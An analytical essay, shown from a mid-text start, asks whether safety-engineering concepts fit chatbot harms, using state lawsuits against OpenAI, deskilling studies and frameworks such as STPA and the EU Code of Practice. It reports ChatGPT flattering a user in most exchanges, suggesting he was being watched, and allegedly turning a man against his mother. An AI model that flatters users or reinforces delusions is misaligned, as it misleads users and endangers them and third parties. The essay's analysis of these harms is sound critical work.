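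Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs. According to Florida's summary, he found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

Ordinary agreement could gradually make a user confident in a false theory. Suppose he puts the odds that his theory is right at 1 to 1,000. He treats each agreeing reply as weak evidence because he assumes that a chatbot would agree slightly more readily with a true theory than with a false one. If each reply multiplies the odds by 1.1, the first raises his belief from 0.1% to 0.11%. After 73 replies he thinks the theory is more likely right than wrong, and after 121 he is 99% sure, although no single reply raises his belief by more than about 2.4 percentage points.

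The user's mistake is using a multiplier of 1.1. If a chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, so the multiplier should be 1 and his belief should not change. To detect this problem, a developer would have to test whole conversations, for example with a simulated user whose claims slowly become more grandiose, and count how often the chatbot objects.

Deciding what the system should do once it detects the problem is harder. Stopping a press protects the operator's hand, but ending a conversation doesn't remove the user's belief. Florida alleges that when government agencies didn't answer Brooks's warnings about his discovery, ChatGPT suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. Someone thinking that way could easily take a sudden refusal as further proof of what they believe.

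A better safe state for the product as a whole may be its previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and restored the previous version. Going back works only if the developer knows that the new version is worse, and OpenAI said afterwards that its main tests before the release had looked good.

The person who gets hurt may never have used the product. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report on a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT turned him against her, and that she did not know it was telling him she was a threat. Functional safety can include victims like her, since the maker of an industrial press must also protect people walking past. But a warning on Soelberg's screen would not have reached her, and a user's free choice to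 trust a chatbot does not excuse harm to someone else.

### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Most of the alleged harms are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of paranoia. The states also mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. The October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better read as one set of allegations than as eight independent investigations.

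OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Its examples include parental controls and reminders to take a break. A federal judge has sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but that ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true. Attorneys general from 42 states are also investigating OpenAI, in an inquiry that Uko, writing for Tom's Hardware, describes as information-gathering rather than a finding of wrongdoing.

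Florida's suit has ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance (Quartz, 2026). The trade practice counts don't require the kind of causal chain that a hazard analysis describes. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida can therefore rely on OpenAI's advertisements, which the state says don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, without tracing an injury to a single reply.

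The test for an unfair practice also differs from a risk assessment. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Unlike a safety engineer, a court can therefore weigh ChatGPT's benefits against its harms. Penalties can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the court can count violations, but that number doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt.

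The causal chain matters again in the negligence counts, where Florida must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the damage. The product liability counts face another obstacle. In separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court accepted this argument, it would remove much of the basis for treating a chatbot like a press, though it would not obviously affect a claim about advertising.

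Florida also asks the court to find that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT are a public nuisance, as the privacy organisation EPIC explains. A public nuisance count concerns harm to the public in general, so it suits damage spread across a population better than the other counts do.

### Measuring a lost skill

Florida alleges that ChatGPT users have lost critical thinking skills and risk "cognitive decline". Much of the research it cites did not measure either. The trial in Pakistan measured doctors' reliance during a single session, and the same doctors might still have performed well on their own the next day. Another source is a survey in which office workers reported putting in less effort.

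The Florida Attorney General's Office relies most on an MIT Media Lab study that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. The office says brain activity almost halved among those who used a language model, and 83% of them couldn't remember a passage they had just written. Both results could occur without any loss of skill, because people remember less of what they didn't compose and their brains are less active during easier tasks. To show that a skill was lost, researchers have to test people without the tool and compare their performance with what it was before they used it, or with that of similar people who never had it.

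*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If lost skill caused the whole difference, it would have led doctors to miss adenomas in 60 of every 1,000 patients.

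The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that explain part of the gap. It also does not show whether the skill comes back. Still, this evidence is much closer to what a safety engineer needs than a brain scan is, because a missed adenoma has a known link to disease.

Other experiments concern skills that people never acquire. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots as a mathematics aid with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but then did 17% worse in an exam that everyone took without a chatbot. Pupils whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers did even better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam, so the design change removed most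 of the harm.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Fifty-two people learned an unfamiliar software library, and those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the rest. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

It is still unclear whether a lost skill is a harm. Suppose AI raises a clinic's detection rate by 3 percentage points, but doctors working without it now detect 6 points less than they used to. If the system is unavailable for 5% of examinations, then averaged over all examinations the clinic gains 2.85 points and loses 0.3. Its patients are better off on average, but those examined while the system is unavailable are worse off than before. If the clinic can no longer function without its supplier, it can also fail in a new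 way.

### An error spread over ten million people

An error that reaches many people can do serious physical harm while barely raising the risk to any one of them. Suppose a chatbot slightly understates the value of cancer screening, and attendance among 10 million users falls from 70% to 69.9%. Then 10,000 more people miss their appointments. If one in 200 of them has a cancer that screening would have caught early, 50 people are diagnosed late.

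These 50 people suffer harm under any of the standards' definitions, but nobody could say who they are, because most people who skip screening would have skipped it anyway. An engineer doesn't need to know in advance who will be hurt, but a press maker finds out afterwards which operator lost a finger. The chatbot's developer would never receive a complaint that pointed to the error.

The developer could detect the effect by giving two groups of users different versions of the answer and comparing their attendance. To detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points reliably, it would need more than 3 million people in each group and access to their medical appointment records. Not many companies have that many users, and few people would want those companies to have their records.

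To count errors, someone would also have to decide what the right answer was. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was poor sourcing, and only 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, though Florida cites the 45% figure as evidence that chatbots are unreliable. The journalists who rated the answers could check them against published reports. But for a disputed question, such as whether a tax cut will help the economy, the people writing a standard would first have to decide which economists were right.

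### Which element is missing

The three harms defeat a hazard analysis in different places.

| | Delusion over months | Lost skill | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Unclear, since the same product drafts emails and keeps people company | Clear, and people use the tool as its maker intends | Clear for most questions |
| Safe state | None within the conversation | None, because switching the tool off exposes the loss | A corrected answer |
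| Agreed truth | Available for a theorem, but not for a user's view of himself | Available, and the output may be right | Missing for disputed questions |
| Unit of severity | A medical diagnosis, if there is one | Only for narrow tasks, such as finding adenomas | Injuries, if anyone can count them |
| Identifiable victim | Yes | Yes for one doctor, but not for a generation of pupils | No |

The most awkward gap is that lost skill has no safe state. Cutting the power makes a press harmless, but shutting down an AI system is dangerous in a clinic whose doctors have come to depend on it. If the developer had followed the usual practice and made the system switch itself off whenever it detected a fault, each shutdown would leave the patient with a doctor who was out of practice.

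### Widening the definitions

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen propose definitions that replace harm with "loss", which means any adverse outcome and expressly includes "negative societal externalities". They define risk as the probability of a loss, "or pattern of losses", combined with its importance to the people affected.

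They use driverless taxis in San Francisco as an example. The fire department reported 74 incidents in which the taxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in the way, and 11 of these were in or near one small, poor district. None definitely injured anyone. Someone who rated each incident separately would find 74 minor delays and miss that one neighbourhood had an unusual share of them. In the screening example too, each user's loss is tiny and only the pattern is serious.

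Koopman and Widen also propose that a system should have to satisfy a set of constraints, of which acceptable risk is only one. They imagine cars that halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would object to such cars, and a separate limit on pedestrian deaths would rule them out. A hospital could similarly set a constraint on how well its pharmacists perform without AI, which the system would have to meet no matter how many poisonings it prevented.

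Koopman and Widen argue against relying on engineers to read the existing terms broadly, because companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest. Their own proposal has a weakness in the phrase "importance to stakeholders". Firefighters can say how much a blocked street matters, but users of a flattering chatbot may say they like it, and people who would disagree, such as their families, may not be consulted.

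The British standard BS 8611, a guide to ethical robot design first published in 2016, goes further by adding the category of "ethical harm", defined as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". Potential sources of this harm, called ethical hazards, include deception and addiction to robots. Brooks's delusions would count as ethical harm, as would pupils learning less mathematics over a school year.

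BS 8611 keeps the familiar steps of identifying hazards, assessing risks and reducing them, so an engineer would know how to begin but would find it much harder to know when the work was finished. "Anything likely to compromise" well-being covers much of ordinary life, and assessors have no common scale for comparing an addicted user with a deceived one. This breadth is tolerable because BS 8611 is a guide, with recommendations and no pass-or-fail requirements, but that also means nobody has had to use the definition to decide whether a product may go on sale.

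### Changing the method

Some safety engineers would keep the definitions and change how analysts look for danger. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses that the people concerned want to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) counts any violation of something those people value as a loss. They then map who or what controls each process. The controllers may be people, teams, programs or AI agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

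STPA is suitable for analysing misleading output for two reasons. Each controller acts on a "process model", which for a person means their beliefs about what is going on, so the method already treats a false belief as a normal cause of an accident. It also doesn't require a malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

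Suppose an AI adviser in a hospital pharmacy checks each prescription against a table of dose limits, and a pharmacist decides whether to release the medicine. In the first step, staff and patients name two losses: a patient is injured, and pharmacists lose the ability to judge doses themselves. The matching hazards are a dangerous dose leaving the pharmacy and pharmacists going months without judging a dose unaided.

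The second step is to map the controls. The pharmacist controls the release of medicines and sees the adviser's result. The pharmacy manager controls how often pharmacists work without the adviser and sees reports of incidents on the wards.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each action could become unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities: an action may be missing, incorrect, mistimed or out of sequence, or it may last too long or stop too soon.

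| Action | How it becomes unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist releases a medicine | The dose is dangerous | A dangerous dose leaves the pharmacy |
| Pharmacist releases a medicine | She does so before the patient's kidney test results arrive | A dangerous dose leaves the pharmacy |
| Manager schedules checks without the adviser | There are none for months | Pharmacists stop judging doses |
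| Manager schedules checks without the adviser | They end after one good month | Pharmacists stop judging doses |

The fourth step is to look for reasons why sensible people would do these things. For example, a child with kidney disease needs an unusually low dose. The adviser has no limit for such patients, so it shows nothing, as its developer designed it to. The pharmacist has learned from thousands of prescriptions that a blank screen means the dose is fine, so she releases the medicine, even though nobody has checked the dose.

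The manager has a false belief too. Incident reports are rare because the adviser catches most errors, but she concludes from their rarity that her pharmacists are as good as ever. The reports are almost no evidence of what the pharmacists could do without the adviser.

These explanations lead to requirements that an engineer can test. The screen must distinguish "within limits" from "not checked". Pharmacists must judge one prescription in 20 before they see the adviser's result. Some of these prescriptions must contain planted errors, and if pharmacists catch fewer than nine in ten, the manager must increase the share that they judge first. About 70 planted errors would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% fairly reliably. This is one of the few ways to measure lost skill in a form that a hospital could act on.

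STPA doesn't produce a probability, so engineers can't use it to decide whether the pharmacy needs a safety function at SIL 1 or SIL 3. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes it as labour-intensive and mainly used where lives are at stake, and proposes using language models to share the work. These models could miss a hazard, as they could when analysing a press. Researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to the most capable AI models, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

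The method also can't widen a standard by itself. ISO 21448 already describes STPA as one technique developers can use. But an engineer who uses it to comply with a vehicle standard will list only injuries as losses, because nothing else counts as harm under that standard. In a map of controls for a public chatbot, the user in the middle would be someone the developer knows very little about.

### The case for staying narrow

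In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on software for nuclear plants, argues that AI companies confuse safety with alignment to human values and have already stretched established terms beyond what safety engineers would recognise. She wants developers to specify the conditions in which an AI system will operate, as makers of automated cars do, because nobody can assess a system's hazards without knowing its intended use.

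In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West add the political argument that vaguer safety terms make dangerous products easier to approve. Nuclear regulators spent decades settling on numerical limits for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing such methods with vague alternatives that let them put AI into military systems which would fail the older tests.

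A single count of all harms can hide a rise in deaths, which supports the worry about blurred targets. Suppose a company's chatbot causes 10 deaths and 1,000 lesser harms in one year, and 20 deaths and 500 lesser harms in the next. If the company counts all harms together, it can report that they fell by almost half. An engineer who counts only deaths and injuries would see that the product had become more dangerous.

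This is a good argument against adding different harms together, but not against recording the lesser ones. The company could report two figures. Koopman and Widen's separate constraints would also prevent the trick, and they accept that ISO 26262 might reasonably keep its narrower terms, as long as it doesn't stop a design team from using wider ones. So the disagreement between them and Khlaaf is smaller than it looks.

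Khlaaf's demand for a stated use means that no one could show that a general-purpose chatbot was safe. The company selling it cannot specify what it is for, as a hospital can for its medicines adviser. Khlaaf might well accept this and conclude that nobody should rely on such a chatbot where lives are at stake. But millions of people already ask chatbots about their health, and under a narrow standard they have no protection until someone writes a different kind of rule.

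### Three instruments without a hazard chain

Such rules exist, though most are voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models and names four risks that providers must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code specifically mentions long exchanges and doesn't require that the manipulation cause physical injury.

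Brooks's case only partly fits the Code's definition of manipulation. The definition covers strategic distortion aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, and "strategic" suggests that somebody has a goal. Florida alleges one, claiming that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. If the flattery was an accident of training, "strategic" fits badly, and a provider would have to treat the flattery as one of the other systemic risks that providers must look for under the Code, such as a risk to public health. The doctors who miss adenomas fit the definition even less, because nobody manipulated them.

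The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to describing these harms in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). It lists "confabulation", meaning confidently stated falsehoods that may mislead users, as a separate risk. Another risk, "information integrity", covers content that doesn't separate fact from opinion or indicate uncertainty, which includes much of what could mislead a whole population. A third, on how people and AI systems work together, includes automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. Together, the three cover most of what Florida complains about, but NIST only suggests actions, which companies can ignore.

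The profile is also subject to political pressure. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the risk framework that the profile builds on. Nobody has a comparable motive to remove crushing injuries from a safety standard for presses. People who disagree about what is true will also disagree about whether a standard should mention false information.

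ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The assessment covers benefits and harms, and considers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A harm does not have to involve a malfunction or an identifiable victim, so the assessment could include all three harms in the table.

| Instrument | Delusion over months | Lost skill | Shared error | What happens if the result is bad |
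|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, as manipulation or a risk to public health | Not named | Mainly if it results from manipulation | The provider must reduce the risk or hold back the model |
| NIST profile | Yes, as emotional entanglement | Partly, as over-reliance | Yes, as confabulation or poor information integrity | NIST suggests actions |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes, if the organisation includes it | Yes, if the organisation includes it | Yes, if the organisation includes it | The organisation records it and decides what to do |

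The instruments that cover the widest range of harms have the weakest requirements. A clinic that followed ISO/IEC 42005 could record that its doctors may become worse at finding adenomas, weigh this against the extra adenomas the AI finds, and keep using the AI. It would at least have a reason to measure its doctors' unaided detection rate. The Polish clinics could compare this rate only because they had kept doing some examinations without the AI.
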